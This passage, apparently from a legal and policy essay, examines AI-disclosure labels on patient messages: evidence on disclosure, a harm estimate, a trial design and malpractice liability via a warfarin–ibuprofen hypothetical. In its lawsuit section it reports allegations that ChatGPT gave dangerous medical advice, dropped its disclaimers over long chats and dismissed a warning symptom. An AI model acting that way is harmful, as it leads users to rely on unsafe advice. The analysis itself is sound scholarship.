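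Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that mandated disclosure fails, but other scholars think they generalize too much from long, badly designed forms. In a 2015 review of the book, Ryan Bubb argued that simpler disclosures can work and that researchers should find out which ones do. An AI label is a few words long, so a patient can read it in seconds, but it adds to the notices she already ignores. The argument that patients are entitled to know when AI is used to communicate with them doesn't depend on whether labels prevent injuries.

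Disclosure can make the person disclosing behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Their suggestions averaged $20.16 when the estimators didn't know about this conflict of interest and $24.16 when they did. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than without the disclosure.

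The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, or they may have felt freer to mislead people who had fair warning. The first explanation doesn't apply as well to clinics, which don't profit from wrong advice in the same way. The second might apply, since a clinic could decide that an AI message needs less testing because the label has already told patients to be careful.

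In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest tended to do so when they would have to disclose it, and then gave better advice. Requiring a label on AI messages could similarly push clinics to have staff review them carefully, but under AB 3030 a clinic can avoid the label with a quick click of approval.

A trial with real patients suggests that notices may affect people's knowledge more than their behavior. For *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (2021), Rose, Sah and colleagues sent letters to about 1,900 Cleveland Clinic patients before their appointments. Patients whose letters disclosed their doctor's payments from industry knew more about the payments, but they didn't trust the doctor less or miss more appointments. Many of the payments may have been harmless, so keeping the appointment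 could have been sensible.

### When disclosure changes the discloser

Some disclosure laws have worked even though few people probably used the information. Since the late 1990s, US water utilities have had to give customers annual reports on contaminants and violations. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) estimated that the larger utilities in Massachusetts, which had to mail the reports directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Customers generally couldn't switch suppliers, but the utilities apparently wanted to avoid reporting violations to them.

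Food labels have had a similar effect on manufacturers. A 2019 meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues found that labeling was associated with 64% less artificial trans fat in products. Local bans and publicity about heart disease may also have contributed.

The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades prevent illness is weaker than it once seemed. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that posting letter grades in Los Angeles restaurants cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalyzed the data and found no convincing effect. They attributed much of the earlier result to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before the grades began.

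In all these cases, the organization could disclose better results by improving its product. A water utility with fewer violations, for example, had fewer to list in the report it mailed. But a clinic that tests its AI carefully has to use the same label as one that doesn't test it at all, so the label gives neither clinic a reason to make its messages more accurate.

Clinics would have such a reason if they had to publish an audited error rate, such as the number of serious mistakes in every 10,000 AI messages. The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies comes closer to this requirement than HB 149 does. The company had advertised a "hallucination rate," the rate at which its AI makes things up, of less than 0.001%. According to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), Pieces must clearly disclose information about its metrics in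 its marketing for five years. However, having to publish an error rate would tempt clinics to look less hard for errors.

### An example with 100,000 messages

A rough calculation shows how much harm a label might prevent. Suppose a clinic sends 100,000 labeled AI messages that no clinician reviews, and that patients would follow the advice if there were no label. The calculation includes only errors that would injure a patient who followed the advice.

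| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with such an error | 0.5% | Illustrative |
| Patients who notice and understand the label | 40% | Close to the German result for noticing |
| Of those, patients who doubt the message because of the label | 10% | No estimate exists |
| Of those, patients who check with someone able to recognize the error | 50% | No estimate exists |
| Checks that correct the error in time | 80% | No estimate exists |

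Of the 500 dangerous messages the clinic sends, the label prevents injury from 8 (500 × 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80), or 1.6%. If patients are as likely to doubt correct messages as dangerous ones, they also make 1,990 unnecessary checks, about 250 for each injury prevented.

Doubling any one of the four percentages for patients would double the number of injuries prevented, but some have more room to rise than others. The label would prevent 20 injuries if every patient noticed it, and 16 if everyone who doubted a message checked it. The share who doubt the message has the most room to rise, because it starts at only 10%.

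Making patients doubt every message isn't useful. If every patient who noticed a label doubted the message, the label would prevent 80 injuries but cause 19,900 unnecessary checks. The most important measure is therefore how much more often patients doubt wrong messages than correct ones. Shekar's results give little reason to expect a plain label to increase that difference.

The next table changes one thing at a time and compares the label with other safeguards.

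| Safeguard | Injuries prevented out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Label, under the starting assumptions | 8 |
| Label, with doubt rising to 50% for wrong messages only | 40 |
| Label with an easy route to a nurse, so that 80% of doubters check | 13 |
| Easy route to a nurse without a label, used by 5% of all recipients | 20 |
| Clinician review that catches a third of errors | 167 |
| Clinician review that catches 60% of errors | 300 |
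| A better model that makes half as many errors | 250 |

Even review as poor as that in Biro's experiment would prevent about 20 times as many injuries as the label. The comparison depends on guesses, but guesses more favorable to the label don't reverse it. If 80% of patients noticed the label, 30% of those doubted the message, 70% of those checked and 90% of the checks worked, the label would prevent 76 injuries, still fewer than half as many as the poor review.

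Extra review would take far more staff time than the label, but it could prevent more injuries per hour. Suppose an extra 30 seconds of checking per message raised the share of errors caught from a third to a half. The checking would take 833 hours and prevent another 83 injuries, or about 10 hours per injury prevented. If staff spent five minutes on each patient's question, the label would take 167 hours and prevent eight injuries, or about 21 hours per injury prevented. The label would do better if patients asked mainly about messages that were wrong.

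The same is true of giving patients a way to reach a nurse. If 5% of recipients used it regardless of whether their message was wrong, the nurses would answer 5,000 questions to prevent 20 injuries. But even without knowing that AI wrote the message, some patients would ask because the advice conflicted with what another doctor had told them or because they had started to feel worse. If 15% of the patients with dangerous messages asked for these reasons, the nurses would prevent 60 injuries.

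A label could also cause injuries by leading patients to ignore correct advice. Suppose 1% of the patients who noticed the label on a correct message, or 398 people, stopped following the advice without asking anyone. If 2% of them were injured as a result, the label would cause eight injuries, as many as it prevented.

### A trial that could settle the question

Researchers could replace most of these guesses with measurements by randomly assigning patients to different notices. The main trial should test the label and the route to a nurse separately, with four groups of patients:

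- no label and the usual contact options
- an AI label and the usual contact options
- no label and a button that sends the message to a nurse
- an AI label and the button

Each patient would stay in the same group for a year, so the researchers could see whether patients stop noticing a label they see often. In California, the groups without labels could receive only messages that a clinician had reviewed. A trial of unreviewed messages would have to take place in a state that allows such messages without a label, and it would probably have to be limited to low-risk topics such as routine normal results.

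The hardest part would be finding the real errors. AI software could screen every message against the patient's chart, and two clinicians who didn't know which group the patient was in could check the messages it flagged. The clinicians should also check a random sample of the other messages to estimate how many errors the software missed. The researchers would be ethically obliged to correct any dangerous error, so they would record what the patient had done before the clinicians found it.

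The main outcome should be the share of wrong messages that patients question minus the share of correct messages that they question. Researchers could also use pharmacy and laboratory records to see whether patients took a wrong dose or skipped a test they needed. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends connecting measurements of AI to hospitals' existing incident-reporting systems, which would help capture injuries. Satisfaction would be a secondary outcome.

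The trial would have to be very large because dangerous errors should be rare. Suppose that, without a label, patients get 5% of wrong messages corrected. The trial would need about 435 wrong messages in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 10%. If 0.5% of messages are wrong, that means about 174,000 messages in total. Detecting an increase to only 6.6%, the effect in the example above, would take about 1.3 million messages. Several large health systems would have to take part.

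A smaller experiment could come first. Volunteers would play a patient with a fictional medical record and a portal containing both correct and dangerous messages, some with AI disclosure labels. They could check the record or write to a nurse. If the labels didn't help attentive volunteers with the record open spot the dangerous messages, they would be unlikely to help busy patients at home.

A trial of patients alone would miss any effect on clinics. Researchers could randomly assign whole clinics either to label every AI draft, including reviewed ones, or to follow California's exemption. They could then plant errors in the drafts and compare how many each group's clinicians caught. Clinicians might check more carefully because patients can see that AI was involved, or less carefully because patients have been warned. Catching even two percentage points more of the errors would prevent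 10 injuries among the 500 dangerous messages in the example, more than patients would prevent by reading the label.

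## Who is liable when an AI message causes harm

Telling a patient that AI wrote a message rarely changes who has to compensate her if the message harms her. A clinician who approves the message is responsible for its advice whether or not it is labeled as AI-written, and the clinician's employer usually shares that responsibility. Disclosure matters more in claims about missing consent, breach of a disclosure law, secret recording, or misleading marketing. US courts have rarely ruled on AI messages to patients, so most of the answers come from older cases.

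### A missed drug interaction

Suppose Ruth, who is 68 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, writes through her clinic's portal to ask what she can take for a sore knee. An AI drafts a reply recommending ibuprofen three times a day. Taking the two drugs together can cause dangerous bleeding. Warfarin is on her medication list, but the draft doesn't mention it. Dr. Lee approves the message after five seconds. Ruth takes the ibuprofen for a week and ends up in the hospital with a bleeding ulcer. Her medical bills, lost income and suffering come to $500,000.

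In a malpractice suit, Ruth would have to prove that Dr. Lee owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician), and caused her injury and losses by doing so. The duty is clear because Ruth is Dr. Lee's patient. An expert witness would probably testify that a competent doctor checks for blood thinners before recommending ibuprofen to a 68-year-old.

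The source of the text doesn't change that standard. Dr. Lee would be just as responsible if she had approved a reply drafted by a medical student. The Federation of State Medical Boards similarly advised in 2024 that physicians who use AI remain responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. An AI label on the message wouldn't help Dr. Lee either, because she has a duty to check the medication list whether or not Ruth knows about the software.

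Dr. Lee could argue that most doctors would have made the same mistake. Biro's experiment with planted errors would give her some support, because courts give weight to what doctors customarily do. But the experiment measured how often physicians missed errors, which doesn't show that missing them was competent, and habitually approving drug advice after a glance is hard to defend as good practice.

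Ruth could also sue the clinic. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and she could argue that the clinic was itself negligent if it chose an unreliable tool or gave its doctors too little time to check drafts. *AI in Health Care* (2026), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments risk negligence claims, and that institutions that authorize such tools take on a duty to supervise them.

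If the clinic had sent the same advice automatically, with California's AI label and a phone number, Dr. Lee might not be liable, but the clinic probably would be. Obeying a safety law doesn't usually prove that someone was careful, because the law may set only a minimum. Ruth's lawyer would ask why the clinic let software recommend a painkiller without checking it against her medication list.

### Whether patients must consent to AI

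A patient can bring a separate claim for lack of informed consent if she wasn't told what she needed to know before deciding on a treatment. About half of US states judge this from the patient's point of view, following *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). In that case, a 19-year-old became paralyzed after back surgery and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon had not told him about the risk of paralysis, which the surgeon put at around 1%. A federal appeals court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment.

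Courts in most other states consider what a reasonable physician would have disclosed. That test currently favors Dr. Lee, because few doctors seem to mention AI drafts. It could favor Dr. Lee less as hospitals start labeling AI-drafted messages, since one hospital's disclosure policy can grow into a practice expected of any reasonable physician.

Under either test, Ruth also has to prove causation. Most courts ask whether a reasonable patient would have refused the treatment if the doctor had disclosed the missing fact.

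The bleeding risk is much easier to sue over than the other fact Dr. Lee left out. Almost any patient on warfarin would want to know about it and would choose another painkiller. But Ruth hardly needs a consent claim over the omission, because recommending ibuprofen to her was itself negligent.

Lawyers disagree about whether the use of AI is material. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that it is material under the *Canterbury* test when AI helps make a medical judgment. Courts already treat who makes a decision, and in what role, as important when another surgeon takes over an operation, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for interpretation. Rodriguez would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in diagnosis or treatment, but not to explain how it works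 or let the patient veto it.

Ruth's message would probably meet that test because the AI chose the drug, but a draft that only put Dr. Lee's own decision into friendlier words probably would not. A general notice on an intake form might not satisfy the proposal, because it wouldn't tell Ruth that AI had a part in this recommendation.

I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing law generally doesn't require doctors to disclose their use of AI, partly because they already rely on journals, colleagues and memories of their training without telling patients. He allowed for exceptions, such as when a patient asks about AI or when the software plays an unusually large role in the decision.

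Some courts have also taken a narrow view of what patients must be told about who is treating them. In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), a patient alleged that her surgeon had exaggerated his experience with an operation. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a surgeon's experience was irrelevant to informed consent, even if the patient asked about it. The legislature later let patients sue doctors who knowingly misrepresent their training or experience. Pennsylvania's consent statute also covers only certain procedures, such as surgery and chemotherapy, so it wouldn't apply to advice about ibuprofen.

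Rodriguez has the better argument when AI effectively makes the decision, because AI is then reading a patient's record and choosing her drug, which a journal article can't do. But surveys showing that patients want to know about AI don't establish that its use is material, since someone can want to know who drafted a message and still follow its advice.

That makes causation the hardest part of Ruth's claim. She would have to convince a jury that a reasonable patient would have refused the ibuprofen if told that AI had drafted the advice and a doctor had approved it. In Landrum's experiment, naming AI as the source only slightly lowered readers' support for following the advice. A jury could reasonably conclude that most patients would still have taken the ibuprofen.

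Mello and colleagues' JAMA framework would support telling Ruth that AI was used, since internal bleeding is serious and she could have asked a pharmacist. But the framework addresses health care organizations' ethical duties to patients, so to recover damages Ruth would still have to prove that the missing notice caused her injury.

### When a clinic breaks a disclosure law

A patient can sometimes use a violation of a safety law to help prove negligence, even if the law gives her no right to sue under it. Lawyers call this negligence per se. California presumes that a defendant was negligent if the plaintiff shows that:

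1. The defendant violated a statute or regulation.
2. The violation caused the injury.
3. The injury resulted from the kind of event the law was meant to prevent.
4. The plaintiff belongs to the group the law was meant to protect.

The defendant can then try to prove that it was careful. Some other states treat a violation only as evidence for the jury to weigh.

If Ruth's clinic had sent the message with no review and no label, it would have violated AB 3030. Ruth is plainly in the group the law protects, and the legislative committee that worked on the bill wanted patients to read AI instructions skeptically. She would still have to prove that a label would have led her to ask someone about the ibuprofen before it hurt her. Experiments suggest that a label often would not have this effect.

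Because Dr. Lee approved the message, AB 3030's exemption probably applies and there is no violation. Ruth could respond that five seconds isn't long enough to read and review medical advice. If the court agreed, the clinic would lose the exemption, but the same evidence would help prove that Dr. Lee was negligent even without the statute. The statutory claim would add little except a presumption that the clinic would have to rebut.

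The record of those five seconds could therefore matter more than any label. Ruth's lawyer could ask for the original draft, the instructions given to the AI, and any log of when Dr. Lee opened and released the message.

In Texas, HB 149 bars private suits, so Ruth couldn't sue over the missing notice itself. She might still offer it as evidence in a malpractice case, but Texas courts don't automatically treat a statutory violation as proof of negligence. In *Perry v. S.N.* (1998), parents sued people who had allegedly seen a day care operator abusing children and failed to report it, as state law required. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because negligence law didn't otherwise require the defendants to report the abuse. A clinic could likewise argue that negligence law didn't require it to disclose AI before HB 149.

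A bar on private suits matters most to patients who weren't injured. California's companion chatbot law lets users recover $1,000 per violation even if their losses are smaller. Texas bars private suits over missing AI notices, so a patient who receives no notice and suffers no harm gets nothing, although the attorney general may be able to collect a penalty.

### Whether a notice protects the clinic

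Suppose Ruth's message had begun with "AI generated this message, which may contain errors." The clinic might argue that she accepted the risk, a defense called assumption of risk. It normally requires that a person knew about a particular danger and chose to face it. Ruth would have known that AI can make mistakes, but not that this message contained one or that ibuprofen could make her bleed.

A clinic could ask patients to waive their right to sue over AI errors, but courts rarely enforce such waivers in medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to sign a release from liability before admitting him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release, reasoning that hospitals provide an essential service and that sick people have little power to bargain and put themselves under the hospital's control.

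There are exceptions. In *Schneider v. Revici* (1987), a woman with breast cancer had turned down conventional surgery and signed a consent form for an unconventional treatment that other doctors advised against. A federal appeals court held that a jury could consider whether she had expressly assumed the risk. Ruth's situation is different because she only asked her own doctor's office about a sore knee.

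Comparative fault is a more realistic defense. It lets a jury reduce a patient's damages if she was partly to blame. If the label told Ruth to call a nurse with any questions and the jury thought she should have called, it might assign her 10% of the fault. In California, she would then receive $450,000. In Texas, a patient who is more than 50% responsible recovers nothing, but a jury is unlikely to assign that much fault to someone who followed her clinic's advice.

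The clinic would have a stronger argument if Ruth's warfarin bottle had a sticker warning her not to take ibuprofen, because the AI label gave her only a general reason for doubt. Even then, she could answer that her doctor's office knew about the warfarin and told her to take ibuprofen anyway.

A judge might not let the jury hear about the AI label. In *Brady v. Urbas* (2015), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that evidence that a patient knew the risks of surgery is generally irrelevant when she sues only for negligence. Agreeing to an operation doesn't mean agreeing to careless treatment, and jurors may confuse the two. The same reasoning could keep out a label offered to show that Ruth was warned. The label might be relevant, though, if the clinic claimed that she had ignored instructions to call.

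### Recordings made without consent

Disclosure matters far more in privacy cases, because recording someone without their knowledge can itself be the violation. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital system in San Diego. He alleges that an ambient scribe recorded his medical appointment without his consent, and that his visit note falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and agreed to it.

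California's law on recording confidential conversations lets people sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, even if they suffered no physical injury. At $5,000 each, unlawful recordings of 1,000 patients would cost a health system $5 million.

A clinic can have a good defense to a privacy claim but a weak one to a malpractice claim over the same AI-assisted visit. If Saucedo's account is right, a truthful notice and his agreement would have defeated the recording claim against Sharp. They would not have protected Sharp from a malpractice claim if the scribe had left out an allergy and his doctor had then prescribed the wrong drug.

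The false consent statement also shows a danger of automating disclosure. A scribe that adds "patient consented to recording" to every note creates evidence of consent for the clinic, whether or not anyone asked the patient. A sentence such as "Dr. Lee carefully reviewed this message" could cause similar trouble if software adds it automatically and the logs show that Dr. Lee approved the message in five seconds.

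### Misleading claims about AI

Deception cases usually concern what companies tell customers about an AI product. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's accuracy claims. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement included no penalty and no compensation for patients. If Ruth's clinic had relied on similar claims when it bought its drafting tool, it might be able to sue the vendor, but it would still be liable to Ruth for its own negligence.

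Eight states are now making broader allegations against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated, share lawyers and used large identical passages in their complaints. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. In early December, the cases were less than two months old.

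An AI label is a poor defense against these claims because nobody disputes that ChatGPT's users know it is software. The states' complaint is about how safe OpenAI made it seem, so OpenAI would need to show that its safety claims were accurate or that its warnings corrected any false impression.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a pastor, is testing several of these theories in a suit he filed in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began using ChatGPT in June 2024 and soon asked it about his health. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb, and the chatbot advised him to consult a health care provider. He alleges that such disclaimers became less frequent as the conversations grew longer.

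He also alleges that the chatbot diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner and limit his movement. On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought immobility was the likely cause. Hours earlier, he had told ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it replied that this was probably "not something dangerous."

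OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). That could help the company argue that Winters shouldn't have relied on the advice. The early disclaimers support this argument, but their alleged disappearance could weaken it, because a user might assume that later advice without them was more reliable.

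Winters makes eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence. For the negligence claim, he argues that OpenAI violated California's ban on practicing medicine without a license and the state's AB 489, which bans AI that implies a licensed person is giving the advice. If the court accepts either argument, it could presume OpenAI was negligent.

The AB 489 theory has two weaknesses. The law took effect more than five months after Winters's injury, and courts don't usually apply new duties to earlier conduct. It also prohibits terms that imply the advice comes from a licensed human, but the complaint relies mainly on ChatGPT's confident tone and detailed recommendations, and Winters knew he was using ChatGPT. The older ban on unlicensed practice avoids both problems, but Winters would have to persuade the court that a company can practice medicine through software.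 Pennsylvania makes a similar argument in its case against Character Technologies.

Disclosure provides a limited defense to unlicensed practice in California. An unusual state law lets unlicensed people offer some alternative treatments if they tell clients in writing that they aren't licensed physicians and meet other conditions. The law doesn't protect certain dangerous acts, such as willfully diagnosing and treating someone in a way that risks serious harm. Winters argues that OpenAI can't use this defense, partly because the company never disclosed that ChatGPT was unlicensed.

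Another suit is closer to Ruth's situation because it involves dangerous drug combinations. The family of Sam Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT recommended doses and practiced medicine without a license. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, the family also relies on the California law against AI that appears to give a licensed professional's advice. No clinician approved those messages, so the family can't sue a doctor for missing the danger.

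ArentFox Schiff reports that the San Francisco court has grouped Winters's case with others under the name "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases." KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families still waiting for an answer to the main question, whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### When the developer shares the blame

Ruth could sue the company that made the drafting tool, but that would be harder than suing her clinic. She would probably argue that the tool was defective because it recommended ibuprofen without checking for warfarin, or that the company didn't warn doctors about such errors.

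The developer might argue that product liability law doesn't apply because software is a service. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed product liability claims about a chatbot's design to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a 14-year-old's death. According to ArentFox Schiff, Character Technologies and Google settled with five families in January 2026, so the case won't produce a final ruling on that question.

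The developer could also rely on the learned intermediary rule, under which makers of prescription drugs and medical devices usually have to warn the doctor instead of the patient. If a court applied the rule to drafting software, a clear warning to Dr. Lee about missed drug interactions might defeat Ruth's claim that the company failed to warn. A label on Ruth's message would then matter very little to that claim.

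Finally, the developer could argue that Dr. Lee's approval was a superseding cause, a later event that ends an earlier party's responsibility. This argument is fairly weak because courts generally don't excuse a defendant when someone else's mistake was foreseeable. Companies that design a tool around human review can foresee that reviewers will miss some errors.

As amended in June 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would have stopped companies that developed, modified, selected or deployed clinical decision support tools from claiming that they were no longer liable because a health worker had failed to override the tool. They could still have asked the jury to assign part of the fault to that worker. California law already prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

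Suppose a jury found the developer 30% responsible for Ruth's $500,000 loss and each defendant paid its own share. The developer would owe $150,000. If Dr. Lee's approval were a superseding cause, the developer would owe nothing. AB 2575 would have ruled out that second result, but it wouldn't have reduced Dr. Lee's duty to check the draft.

The June version of AB 2575 would also have let health workers request information about the software's training data, known risks and testing. By late August, the bill covered only liability and worker protections, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026). Supporters quoted in a National Nurses United press release wanted to stop developers from scapegoating workers who had used a tool. Hospitals objected to the protection for workers who override the software. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the bill would have barred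 hospitals from taking action against such workers even if a patient was harmed.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. In his veto message, according to Nonalgorithmic, he objected to having the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards and didn't discuss the liability provision. It is therefore unclear whether he would sign a bill that contained only that provision. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had prioritized, but that this bill was one of two on health care AI that they lost to vetoes.

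Other states introduced liability bills in 2026 that would have changed Ruth's options. Manatt Health describes one that would have expanded malpractice law to cover excessive reliance on AI, and another that would have limited chatbot companies' ability to disclaim liability for harmful advice. A third, which died, would have made chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries, so patients wouldn't have to prove carelessness. None of the state bills had passed by mid-year. U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would require AI developers to take reasonable care, make developers and the organizations using their systems share liability for foreseeable harm, and let injured people sue.

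For now, who ultimately pays may depend on the vendor's contract with the clinic, which can limit what the vendor owes if a draft is wrong. Ruth didn't sign that contract, so it generally wouldn't stop her from suing the vendor. But if the clinic paid her, it might be unable to recover any of that money from the vendor. ArentFox Schiff advises health care organizations to negotiate contracts that require vendors to cover losses from AI errors, and to check that their own insurance covers those losses too.

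### How jurors assign blame

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people judge a doctor partly by how her decision compares with the AI's. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then injured. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably if she followed it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice didn't give her similar protection.

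That finding doesn't help Dr. Lee much, because recommending ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin isn't standard care. The draft made a dangerous recommendation seem ordinary, but a juror who learned how the two drugs interact would probably recognize it as a mistake.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was used, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The results for a missed lung cancer followed the same general pattern.

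Jurors may therefore be much harsher on a doctor who ignores a correct warning than on one who misses a problem the AI also missed. If Ruth's portal software had displayed a warning about warfarin beside the draft, Dr. Lee's legal position would be far worse. Clinics that add an error checker to their drafting tools may prevent injuries, but they will also create evidence against any clinician who dismisses a correct alert.

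The order of the review may also matter. In a later experiment by members of the same group, about three quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with about half when the radiologist had also looked at it beforehand. Jurors who reacted similarly would be more likely to side against Dr. Lee if she read the draft before forming her own view.

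These participants read short descriptions and didn't deliberate with other jurors or hear days of testimony. The AI in the radiology cases also missed something, whereas Ruth's AI recommended a harmful drug. None of these experiments varied whether the patient had known about the AI. A label might make jurors see the clinic as honest, or learning about undisclosed AI might make them angry enough to raise the damages.

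### What a notice changes for each side

Malpractice insurers apparently think disclosure helps the doctors they cover. PICA's *Should Physicians Disclose the Use of AI to Patients?* (2026) recommends disclosing AI that meaningfully affects care or communication, even where no law requires it. PICA has a financial interest in avoiding claims, so its advice is some evidence that it expects disclosure to reduce them. However, it offers no claims data to support the advice, and the notices cost it nothing.

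The table shows how a truthful notice could affect the people and companies in Ruth's case.

| Party | Protection gained | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A chance to question the advice, and knowledge that software was involved | Some claims about missing consent or deception, and possibly part of her damages |
| Dr. Lee | An answer to the charge that she hid the AI | Almost none, though a false statement that she reviewed the draft could be used against her |
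| The clinic | A defense to penalties for missing notices | The likelihood that patients won't ask about the AI |
| The developer | A possible argument that Ruth should have been careful | The likelihood that an injured patient won't know to sue it |

Knowing about the AI could help Ruth more after the injury than before it. If the message were labeled, her lawyer would know to request the draft and investigate the developer, which could matter if the clinic's insurance didn't cover all her losses. Otherwise, she might sue Dr. Lee for a simple mistake and never ask who wrote the advice.

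The same knowledge could give her less time to sue the developer. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), a patient sued her surgeon and only later learned that a surgical stapler might have caused her injury. The California Supreme Court held that her time to sue the stapler's maker didn't have to start until she had reason to suspect the product. Ruth could make the same argument if nobody had told her about the AI. If her message had carried a label, the developer would argue that she had reason to suspect its software as soon as she learned the advice was wrong.

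The clinic gains the most certain protection, because giving the notice avoids statutory penalties. In Texas, those penalties could exceed $10,000 if the clinic ignored the attorney general's warning. But the $500,000 it owes Ruth in this example would probably stay the same or fall only slightly.

A patient with a smaller injury might get nothing either way. If Ruth had stopped the ibuprofen after two days and had only a stomachache and a $300 bill, few lawyers would take her malpractice case, because expert witnesses alone would cost far more than she could recover. A right to sue for a fixed sum when the AI notice is missing would give her a practical claim, but neither AB 3030 nor HB 149 includes that right.
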